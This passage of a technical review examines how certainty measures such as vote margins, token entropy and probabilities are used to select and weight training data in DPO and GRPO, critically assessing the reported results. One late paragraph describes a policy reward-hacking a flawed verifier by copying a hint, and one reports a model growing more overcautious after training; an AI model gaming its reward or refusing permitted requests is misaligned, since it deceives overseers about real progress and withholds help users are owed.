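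## Choosing and weighting preference pairs by certainty in DPO

Besides the stated confidence that CDPO uses, DPO training can use certainty measured by votes or token probabilities. These measures can decide which output of a pair counts as preferred, how much the pair contributes to the loss, or which of its tokens contribute. Training teaches the model to imitate a confident mistake only if certainty decides which output is preferred.

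### Ranking solutions by certainty

In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) build preference data without human labels or known answers. In their method, RLSF, a model ranks its own solutions once, before training begins. For each question, the frozen model starts ten solutions from its ten most probable first tokens and continues each by always choosing the most probable next token. Each solution's score is the top-two gap, averaged over the tokens of its final answer. In each pair, the solution with the higher score is preferred.

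Van Niekerk and colleagues then train in two ways. One puts the pairs straight into DPO's usual loss. The other trains a reward model on them and runs PPO against it, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. The table gives accuracy and then calibration error, both in percentage points, when the model writes a single answer:

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | RLSF with DPO | RLSF with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
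| Qwen2.5-7B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1), MultiArith | 79.4 / 20.8 | 71.6 / 25.1 | 78.1 / 18.4 |
| The same model, GSM8K | 53.7 / 42.9 | 50.7 / 38.2 | 58.6 / 41.9 |
| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 98.1 / 7.4 | 96.1 / 10.5 | 98.8 / 7.8 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.6 / 12.2 | 84.7 / 17.4 | 88.1 / 12.5 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy (science) | 97.0 / 16.1 | 97.1 / 18.8 | 97.0 / 5.1 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 / 25.1 | 59.8 / 30.9 | 61.1 / 19.6 |

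Van Niekerk and colleagues' results don't support their claim that RLSF improves calibration on every task without harming accuracy. The PPO version lowered calibration error in four of the six comparisons. The DPO version raised it in five, and lowered accuracy in all four mathematical comparisons.

The two largest calibration gains also have simple explanations. On ARC Easy, the untrained model was right 97% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 3 of its 16 points of calibration error. The rest was underconfidence, and a method that favours certainty could reduce that just by making the model more certain. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 6.7 points and calibration error fell by 5.5, so the rise in accuracy alone could explain the fall.

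When the untrained models wrote ten solutions and kept the most certain one, they scored 58.5% (Qwen) and 89.2% (Gemma) on GSM8K, close to the PPO policies' scores with a single answer. Training therefore seems to have saved computing time more than it added ability, which is consistent with sharpening. The study had no control with randomly ranked solutions. Its comparison run, PPO with a strong public reward model, was a weak baseline because it ended below the untrained model on all four mathematical tests.

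### Weighting pairs by the vote margin

Votes can both make the pairs and weight them. In Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO), which Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, introduced, the policy answers each question $k$ times. The preferred response $y^+$ comes from the most common answer and the rejected response $y^-$ from the least common. With $V$ for the number of votes, the pair's weight is

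$$w = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}.$$

Let $m$ be DPO's margin between the two responses, measured from the policy at the start of the round. The loss is

$$L = -w \log \sigma(m) - \frac{w}{|y^+|} \log \pi(y^+ \mid x).$$

The second term directly raises the probability of the preferred response, which plain DPO can lower.

With eight samples, a pair whose answers have six votes and one vote has a weight of 0.625, and a pair with three and two has a weight of 0.125. Prasad and colleagues would exclude the second pair on the mathematics benchmarks, because they discard questions on which the top answer has fewer than half the votes. In the second round they raise this threshold to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH.

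They trained the base version of Llama-3-8B for two rounds, with new problems that a related model had written. The table compares ScPO with the same training at a constant weight of 1, and with a similar method that uses correct answers:

| Accuracy with a single answer | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | MATH, round 1 | MATH, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weight | 58.5% | 62.6% | 15.9% | 18.7% |
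| Vote-margin weight | 61.0% | 63.9% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| Correct answers | 61.4% | 64.3% | 18.6% | 20.3% |

The untrained model scored 41.2% on GSM8K and 14.5% on MATH, so after two rounds the constant weight produced 94% of the gain on GSM8K and 81% on MATH. Prasad and colleagues say that the weighted loss did better in every case, but on MATH after round 2, with voting among eight answers, it scored 24.6% and the constant weight scored 25.6%.

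The threshold made at least as much difference as the weight. On MATH, requiring half the votes instead of a tenth raised first-round accuracy from 15.4% to 17.4% and widened the accuracy gap between preferred and rejected responses from 18 to 57 points. Requiring 70% widened the gap to 68 points but left fewer than 700 pairs, and first-round accuracy fell to 14.8%.

### Selecting reliable pairs with a second model

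A separate model can judge which pairs to trust. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, a paper from the AAAI conference, call their version UPO. A reward model ranks the policy's responses, and an estimator then predicts whether each resulting pair is in the right order. The estimator starts as a copy of the policy and first trains on labelled preferences. It judges every pair ten times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. If $p_t$ is its prediction on run $t$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $T$ runs, its uncertainty is

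$$B = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction. Pairs with a low $B$ have a higher chance of entering the training data.

$B$ measures disagreement between the runs. If half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1, $B$ is about 0.37. If every run gives the same value, $B$ is zero, whether that value is 0.9 or 0.5. A pair therefore counts as reliable even if the estimator consistently favours neither response.

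UPO also softens the label of each selected pair:

$$L = -(1-\alpha) \log \sigma(m) - \alpha \log \sigma(-m).$$

An $\alpha$ of zero gives ordinary DPO, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the reversed preference. The published formula is $\alpha = 1/(P+1)$, where $P$ is the probability of selecting the pair. It must contain an error, because $P$ is at most 1, so $\alpha$ would always be at least 0.5 and the intended order would never get more weight than the reversed one.

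Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested UPO on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. Ordinary DPO won 9.1% of the comparisons and UPO 13.0%. Without the softened labels UPO's figure was 12.7%, and without the estimator it was 10.8%. As with ScPO, selection mattered more than weighting. (The paper gives the same 13.0% as the result after three rounds and as the result after one, so it is unclear which stage these comparisons describe.)

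The certainty in UPO comes from a model that learned from labelled preferences, not from the policy itself. In this respect it is much like the uncertainty of the reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles. UPO therefore provides little evidence about whether a policy can safely judge itself.

### Training only on the uncertain tokens

In ConfPO, certainty has no say over which response is preferred. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, take preference pairs labelled by other models and use the policy's certainty only to mask tokens. They start from SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities. ConfPO takes that average over the set $S(y)$ of tokens whose probability is no higher than the mean token probability of the response:

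$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|S(y_w)|} \sum_{t \in S(y_w)} \log p_t(y_{w,t}) - \frac{\beta}{|S(y_l)|} \sum_{t \in S(y_l)} \log p_t(y_{l,t}) - \gamma\right).$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin that the preferred response should reach. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20, the loss uses only the last two, which are below the mean of 0.668. The mask kept about 40% of tokens at the start of training and between 45% and 49% at the end.

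The mask is based on the idea that unlikely tokens already produce most of the update. Raising the logit, or raw score, of a token with probability $p$ changes its log-probability at a rate of $1-p$, which is 0.8 when $p$ is 0.20 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Yoon and colleagues measured the gradients and confirmed this pattern. When they trained on the likely tokens alone, the policy learned to separate preferred from rejected responses on those tokens, but its answers did not improve.

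The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length. The random mask keeps the same share of tokens as ConfPO:

| Model | SimPO | ConfPO | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 27.1% | 28.9% | 23.3% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 37.0% | 39.1% | not tested |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 27.0% | 28.3% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 48.8% | 49.1% | not tested |

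ConfPO's gains over SimPO are small for a benchmark of 805 questions, although it was also ahead on all four models on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. The comparison with a random mask is more informative, because it shows that the choice of tokens matters, not just their number. Without the length correction, ConfPO's lead on the Llama-3 base model was 7.0 points instead of 1.3, so longer answers probably account for much of the raw gain. Adding ConfPO's mask to DPO raised the corrected win rate by 5.2 points on the Mistral base model and 4.0 on the Llama one. That comparison is less fair, because the DPO models were ready-made checkpoints from another group.

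Yoon and colleagues also tested for overoptimisation. They trained many versions of the two base models with different settings and plotted win rate against divergence from the starting model. ConfPO's curve lay above SimPO's, and they attribute this to ConfPO avoiding divergence on tokens that carry little preference information. The result is good evidence that ConfPO improves more for a given divergence, but weaker evidence that it is harder to overoptimise, because a curve can be higher everywhere and still fall as divergence grows, and because Gao and colleagues found that divergence is a poor way to compare algorithms.

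### Whether errors build up between rounds

In self-rewarding training, the policy writes several responses, ranks them itself, trains on the resulting pairs and then repeats the process. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) studies a version that ranks responses by DPO's implicit reward, so a response ranks higher the more training has already raised its probability.

Their remedy compares the current policy's ranking of five responses with the ranking that the previous round's policy gives. Let $C$ be the share of response pairs that both put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. (They calculate it from Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, as $(\tau+1)/2$.) The loss combines each pair with its reverse:

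$$L = -C \log \sigma(m) - (1-C) \log \sigma(-m).$$

Like IPO's loss, this one has a best margin, where $\sigma(m) = C$. This margin is about 1 at $C = 0.73$ and about 2.4 at $C = 0.92$.

Although the stated aim is to learn less from unreliable pairs, $C$ is a single number for the whole round, so it softens reliable and unreliable pairs equally. A softening of fixed size, which Wang, He and colleagues also tested, is therefore the natural control. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and four multiple-choice benchmarks, with starting scores of 49.4% for Llama-2 and 80.2% for Llama-3:

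| Source of the preferences | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own ranking | 48.0% | 40.1% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Own ranking with an added penalty | 48.4% | 48.1% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Own ranking, fixed softening | 48.2% | 50.0% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| CREAM | 48.8% | 50.5% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Outside reward model and known answers | 58.9% | 59.4% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

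Llama-2 lost more than nine points, a few in the first round and many more in the second, as would be expected if errors accumulated. Repeated DPO alone can't be the cause, because the same model improved when the preferences came from outside the model. Two rounds of training on the policy's own rankings did little harm to Llama-3, which started out much stronger.

On Llama-2, the fixed softening protected almost as well as CREAM, so avoiding overconfident labels mattered more there than measuring consistency. On Llama-3, CREAM was two points better than the fixed version. Wang, He and colleagues report that regularisation also helped prevent decline in later rounds.

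Consistency between rounds is still a doubtful measure of reliability. With unsoftened labels, successive Llama-3 policies ranked only 39% and then 46% of response pairs in the same order. With CREAM, the figures rose to 73% and 92%, yet the policies' rankings were right at most about 70% of the time. Successive policies are similar, so they can share mistakes, as the members of a reward-model ensemble can. Softened labels also change the policy less, which makes its next ranking more similar to the last. This raises $C$ and so reduces the softening, whether or not the rankings have become more accurate.

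### Fixed labels and repeated rounds

RLSF avoids this feedback because its rankings are fixed, so the policy can't alter the labels it trains on as it becomes more certain. Shafayat and colleagues' fixed pseudo-labels were more stable than fresh votes for the same reason. But overoptimisation can still occur with fixed labels, as Rafailov and colleagues observed in DPO. In the PPO version of RLSF, the policy can exploit the reward model. RLSF's reward models agreed with human preferences on 76% and 81% of pairs in a mathematics test, compared with about 97% for the best models trained on preference data.

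Fixed labels also preserve the starting model's tendencies. When van Niekerk and colleagues applied RLSF to XSTest, a set of prompts that tests whether models are too cautious, Gemma 2 became more overcautious.

ScPO fixes its labels within a round and takes new votes between rounds, so changes in the policy affect the labels more slowly. Suppose the right answer to a question is 7, and the policy answers 5 four times, 7 three times and 2 once. The first round trains the policy to prefer 5 to 2, with a weight of 0.375. If training shifts the votes to six for 5 and two for 7, the next round trains it to prefer 5 to the right answer, with a weight of 0.5. This pair passes even the stricter threshold for GSM8K. Weighting by the vote margin therefore gives a mistake more influence as the policy becomes more certain of it.

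Prasad and colleagues found that the vote share of the winning answer grew with each round. By then the eight samples often agreed completely, so they drew eight more at a higher temperature to find a response to reject. Accuracy changed as follows:

| ScPO | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, single answer | 41.2% | 61.0% | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| GSM8K, vote among eight | 51.8% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
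| MATH, single answer | 14.5% | 17.4% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| MATH, vote among eight | 18.2% | 25.7% | 24.6% | 24.7% |

After the first round, single answers moved closer to the votes while the votes stopped improving, as the sharpening theory predicts. UPO also levelled off, with win rates against the starting model of 69.9%, 71.5% and 70.2% over three rounds. The final dip is small enough to be noise.

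None of these declines resembles the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, but their policy took a new vote at every update and collapsed only after hundreds of updates, whereas ScPO took three sets of votes. ScPO also used accuracy on about 800 problems with known answers to choose which checkpoint to keep from each round, which would hide any decline within a round. Of these five methods, only ConfPO has a published curve of quality against divergence. The RLSF results are final scores, and those for ScPO, UPO and CREAM show accuracy or win rate after each round but not how far the policy had moved.

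## Weighting and masking tokens by certainty in GRPO

ConfPO masks tokens in preference pairs. Similar methods for GRPO keep a verifiable reward, which determines whether a rollout becomes more or less likely, and use certainty only to set how much each token or question counts. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but tokens that the policy is certain of already count for little because, as in ConfPO, a token sampled with probability $p$ pushes its own logit by only $1-p$ per unit of advantage.

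Some researchers drop the tokens that the model predicts with high certainty because they contribute so little to learning, while others reduce the influence of the uncertain tokens because they dominate the update and make it noisy.

### Training on the most uncertain fifth

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in answer to AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, roughly that of a choice between two tokens when one has a probability of 99.9%. Only 20% exceeded 0.672, which corresponds to a 60–40 choice. The most uncertain tokens, which Wang, Yu and colleagues call forking tokens, were often words that begin a new step, such as "however", "since" and "suppose", while the most certain ones completed words, formulas or code. Lowering the sampling temperature did more harm at forking tokens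 than at the others, and raising it did less harm.

Their mask multiplies each token's advantage by 1 if its entropy is among the highest 20% in the batch and by 0 otherwise. They added it to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty, raises the upper clipping limit and skips questions whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. (The DAPO problem set, on which they trained, comes from the same work.) The table gives average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks, and the gains in percentage points:

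| Qwen3 base model | All tokens | Top 20% | Gain on AIME 2024 and 2025 | Gain on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| 14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | +5.0 | +2.0 |
| 32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | +9.4 | +1.5 |

Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more. That is true on AIME, but each AIME set has only 30 problems, and on the other benchmarks the 32B model gained no more than the 14B one. The 32B model already scored above 90% on two of those, so it had little room to improve on them.

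In the reverse experiment, training the 8B model on only the most certain 80% of tokens lowered accuracy substantially, so these tokens can't replace the uncertain ones. The evidence that training on the most certain tokens does harm comes only from the two larger models, since leaving them out hardly changed the 8B model's results. The exact cut-off mattered little. Keeping the most uncertain 10% or 50% of tokens gave similar accuracy at 8B, and keeping 10% was only slightly worse than keeping 20% at the larger sizes.

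Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the mask helps the policy explore, because overall entropy stayed higher when the mask kept 20% of tokens than when it kept 10%, 50% or all of them. Responses also grew longer, by 24% at 32B and 61% at 14B, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning per problem. The 32B model's advantage carried over to programming problems, although it had trained on mathematics. The mask also gave better results on Llama-3.1-8B, but AIME scores were so low with and without it that Wang, Yu and colleagues find this result less convincing.

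### GRPO-SG

Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, start from the same factor of $1-p$. They show that the size of a token's gradient lies between two multiples of $w(1-p)$, where $w$ is the token's weight, and argue that smaller gradients help a policy to do well on new problems. Their method, GRPO-SG, therefore gives lower weights to uncertain tokens:

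$$w = \mathrm{clip}\big(2\,[\sigma(h/9) - 0.25],\ 0.9,\ 1.4\big).$$

Here $h$ is the logit of the sampled token. A logit of 5 gives a weight of 0.9, a logit of 10 about 1.0 and a logit of 20 about 1.3. Each update treats $w$ as a constant, so that the policy can't increase its objective by changing $w$.

The correction is small. Suppose a token with probability 0.99 gets the highest weight and one with probability 0.3 gets the lowest. The first token's push rises from 0.01 to 0.014 and the second's falls from 0.7 to 0.63, so the uncertain token's push is still 45 times as large, down from 70 times. A logit is also only a rough guide to certainty, because probabilities depend on the gaps between logits. If two candidates for the next token both have a logit of 20 and all other logits are much lower, each has a probability of about one half, yet GRPO-SG would raise the weight of either.

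Le and colleagues compared GRPO-SG with plain GRPO and with the 80/20 mask:

| Task and model | GRPO | 80/20 mask | GRPO-SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 training problems | 40.6% | 39.9% | 43.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B, 57,000 training problems | 41.2% | 41.6% | 42.3% |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 42% | 50% | 63% |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 85% | 91% |
| Questions with a search tool, Qwen2.5-3B | 13.8% | 18.6% | 27.3% |
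| Questions with a search tool, Qwen3-4B | 35.5% | 35.4% | 39.7% |

(The last row averages the seven scores, because two of the averages in the paper don't match the scores.) GRPO-SG came first in every row. Its gains in mathematics were small, and about half of the gain on Qwen3-4B came from a single benchmark. Its gradients also fluctuated less than GRPO's.

As a control, Le and colleagues reversed the rule by giving each token a weight of $2-w$. On the logic puzzles, the reversed version did about as well as plain GRPO. This suggests that the direction of the weighting matters, but reversing the weights also changed which updates are clipped. GRPO-SG multiplies the probability ratio by the weight before clipping it to between 0.8 and 1.24. According to the published formula, a token with a weight above 1.24 therefore starts out above the upper limit, so a correct rollout doesn't update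 it, although an incorrect one still lowers its probability. In the reversed version, the most certain tokens get weights as low as 0.6 and start out below the lower limit, so correct rollouts update them but incorrect ones don't.

Another test raises more doubt about the role of certainty. Replacing the 9 in the formula with 20 makes nearly all the weights the same. Accuracy on the puzzles was still 55%, so about 60% of the gain over GRPO remained. A uniform weight of 0.9 would let a token's probability grow by 38% instead of 24% before clipping stops it, so part of GRPO-SG's gain may come from looser clipping. Researchers could test this by changing the clipping limits without using any weights.

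### SA-AH-GRPO

Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, reduce the influence of uncertainty only in rollouts with a negative advantage. They argue that every token of a successful rollout deserves full credit, whereas an uncertain choice in a failed one is a poor guide to what went wrong. In a failed rollout, the token at position $t$ gets the weight

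$$w_t = \exp\!\left(-0.5 \sum_{s=1}^{t} \frac{H(p_s)}{\log V}\right),$$

and in the others every weight is 1.

The sum runs over all positions so far, so a token's weight depends on the uncertainty of earlier tokens as well as its own. A low-uncertainty token late in a response can get a much lower weight than a high-uncertainty one near the beginning. Early in training, the average term in the sum was about 0.029 and responses were about 243 tokens long, so the last token would have a weight of about 0.03. The method therefore mostly penalises the openings of wrong answers, even when the mistake comes near the end.

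The results give little support to the method. Chawla and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 800 GSM8K problems with a single random seed, and tested them on 500 others:

| Final accuracy | Untrained | GRPO | Discount on all rollouts | SA-AH-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.2% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 84.6% |

The untrained scores given here are the measured ones. The paper's main comparison subtracts 1.5 points from each to allow for differences in prompt format, which makes every method's gain look larger. No method made a notable gain on the 3B model. On the 1.5B model, SA-AH-GRPO ran for 180 updates and the other methods for 150. After 150 updates, SA-AH-GRPO led GRPO by one point, or five problems.

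Chawla and colleagues also claim that SA-AH-GRPO cut the variance of training rewards 3.6-fold on the 3B model. However, the paper gives exactly the same variance for GRPO on the 1.5B and 3B models, 0.0885, and the same average divergence from the reference model. Two models are very unlikely to agree so closely, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other. On the 1.5B model, SA-AH-GRPO's variance was about twice the figure given for GRPO. A version that gave more weight to uncertain stretches ended below plain GRPO, at 63.4%, but so did the versions that gave them less weight in every rollout.

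### Whether model size or task explains the disagreement

The mask's large gains came in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, while supporters of the opposite approach tested no model above 8 billion. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better able to use the extra exploration. The results of Le and colleagues only partly fit this explanation, since the mask made little difference to their 7B model in mathematics but helped even a 3B model on puzzles.

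The mask clearly beat plain GRPO on Le and colleagues' puzzles but not in mathematics. The difference in tasks doesn't explain the disagreement, though, because GRPO-SG was ahead of the mask on every task. GRPO-SG also beat plain GRPO on the puzzles, as did two other methods that limit the influence of improbable tokens. Since opposite rules both helped there, the benefit may come from something they share, or plain GRPO may have been a weak baseline for those puzzles.

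The rules also conflict less than they seem to, because the mask uses the entropy of a position and GRPO-SG uses the logit of the token sampled there. Suppose that one token has a probability of 0.99 and the policy samples another with a probability of 0.01. The gradient on the sampled token's logit is then 0.99 per unit of advantage. The position's entropy is only about 0.056, so the mask drops the token, and GRPO-SG will probably give it a low weight too. Both methods could therefore reduce noise from unlikely tokens, while the mask keeps positions where several tokens are plausible.

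### Entropy collapse and the sign of the advantage

Under verifiable rewards, token entropy can fall almost to zero early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. Rollouts for the same question then become nearly identical, leaving GRPO little to compare. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) summarises an explanation from Cui and colleagues (2025), who also introduced the KL-Cov penalty. They attribute the collapse mainly to tokens whose probability and advantage have a strong positive covariance, which means that likelier tokens also tend to earn higher advantages.

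A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 shows why covariance matters. Suppose that each update moves the logits directly by a small step $\eta$. Per unit of advantage, rewarding the likelier token lowers entropy by about $0.107\eta$, and rewarding the other raises it by about $0.249\eta$. The policy samples the likelier token more often, and $0.7 \times 0.107$ equals $0.3 \times 0.249$ apart from rounding. The two effects therefore cancel if advantages are unrelated to probability. Entropy falls if the likelier token also tends to lead to right answers. A penalty has the opposite effect from a reward:

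| Sampled token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Giving more weight to likely tokens in right rollouts, or to unlikely tokens in wrong ones, would therefore make entropy collapse worse. GRPO-SG's weights would do the first, but its clipping blocks many of those updates. SA-AH-GRPO shifts weight towards right rollouts. Chawla and colleagues claim that it prevents entropy collapse, but entropy in their 3B run fell by about two-thirds. The 80/20 mask removes the most certain tokens from both kinds of rollout. Each of these tokens has only a small effect on entropy. A rewarded token with a probability of 0.99 lowers it by about $0.0009\eta$, less than a hundredth of the effect at 0.7. But there are many more of these tokens, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and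 Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies its strongest KL penalty to low-entropy tokens with high covariance.

Clipping also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for random rewards and under certain conditions, clipping updates with negative advantages raises entropy and clipping those with positive advantages lowers it. Its experiments in mathematics showed the same pattern with verifiable rewards. *DLER* (2025) found that the clipped tokens were often improbable tokens at uncertain positions, and that raising the upper limit reduced the collapse in entropy. A uniform weight of 0.9 in GRPO-SG would loosen the upper limit and tighten the lower one, and both changes should preserve entropy. This could reconcile GRPO-SG with the 80/20 mask, since both might work by preserving entropy.

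The sign of the advantage doesn't always predict how a weighting will affect entropy. GTPO gives extra credit to tokens the model was uncertain about in correct rollouts and further penalises tokens it was certain about in incorrect ones, which should keep entropy high. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training. A 7B model trained with GTPO still scored 71.0% on MATH500, compared with 77.2% for DAPO, the best method in the comparison. Low entropy therefore doesn't necessarily come with the collapse in accuracy seen with certainty rewards.

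Accuracy can also collapse under a verifiable reward. In the same comparison, a 7B run used Clip-Cov, a method that limits updates on tokens with high covariance, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between updates 3,600 and 4,000. Responses reached the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly all rollouts then failed, so most groups had no differences in reward to help the policy recover. But neither kind of collapse is inevitable. When Jin and colleagues trained a model on programming tests, entropy stayed high throughout with 8, 12 or 16 rollouts per problem.

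### Growing confidence in wrong answers

In *Momentum for Reasoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked entropy separately in right and wrong rollouts during GRPO. They measured it at tokens that were among the most uncertain 10% of a rollout and whose probability had changed noticeably since training began. Entropy at these tokens fell in both groups, but it fell faster and ended lower in wrong rollouts. They call this hallucinated certainty. A fall only in right rollouts would have been a sign of learning. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose confidence approached 1 in both right and wrong answers.

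The answer key never rewarded those wrong answers, so the confidence must have another cause. Training on right answers may make the policy more certain in general, including on questions it can't solve. Token selection may also exaggerate the effect, because wrong rollouts come disproportionately from hard questions and the selected tokens change as the policy does. The measurements therefore show that confidence rose in wrong rollouts, but not that the policy became more confident of the same mistakes.

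Chen, Shen and colleagues' remedy, ISPO, changes the reward. At the selected tokens, it adds a small bonus for entropy in wrong rollouts, with an extra penalty where entropy drops below 0.3, and a bonus for certainty in right ones. It also rewards right rollouts and penalises wrong ones according to how much the written reasoning raises the probability of the final answer. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ISPO averaged 55.4% over five mathematical benchmarks. The average fell to 51.7% without the extra penalty, and to 48.0% with the same token reward for right and wrong rollouts. These comparisons are better evidence than the one with plain GRPO, because GRPO's 44.1% came from another paper.

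A drawback of ISPO is that it still updates the policy when every rollout is wrong, based only on the policy's own probabilities. GRPO would make no update in this case. ISPO's entropy bonus makes some of the wrong answers more likely because the policy was less sure of them. This may help the policy find a right answer later, but the verifier provides no guidance until it does.

### Weighting whole questions

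SEED-GRPO uses certainty to weight questions instead of tokens, and measures it by the semantic entropy of a group's answers, as EMPO does. The weight multiplies the advantages of all of a question's rollouts by the same number, so it can't change which rollouts become more likely.

When only one of a question's eight rollouts is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65, whatever the wrong answers are. Semantic entropy is about 0.38 if the seven wrong rollouts all give the same answer, and about 2.08, the maximum, if all eight answers differ. A weight that falls as semantic entropy rises concentrates training on the first kind of question, where the policy is making a consistent mistake. The policy learns less from the second kind, where the right rollout is more likely to be a lucky guess but may also be a rare success on a hard problem. A weight that rises with semantic entropy does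 the reverse. Neither weight helps if all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, because every advantage is then zero.

### Mistakes at certain tokens

Masking tokens that the policy is certain of also prevents their correction. Suppose the policy writes 7 × 8 = 54 and gives 54 a probability of 0.99. The verifier rejects the final answer, but the 80/20 mask drops the wrong number from the update. The penalty reaches only uncertain tokens elsewhere in the rollout, which may have been good choices. Plain GRPO would correct the number, but slowly, with a push of 0.01 per unit of advantage. GRPO-SG would raise this to 0.014 at most.

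Errors in the reward are even harder for a mask to handle. In the verifier experiment by Moya and colleagues, copying a flawed hint earned the same reward as solving the problem. The 80/20 mask would drop most of the copied digits, since the policy is nearly certain of them once it starts copying. But while copying and solving are both still likely, the token that decides between them is uncertain, so the mask keeps it and training reinforces the hack. Once the policy almost always copies, the mask drops that token too, and even a corrected verifier could no longer discourage the hack there.
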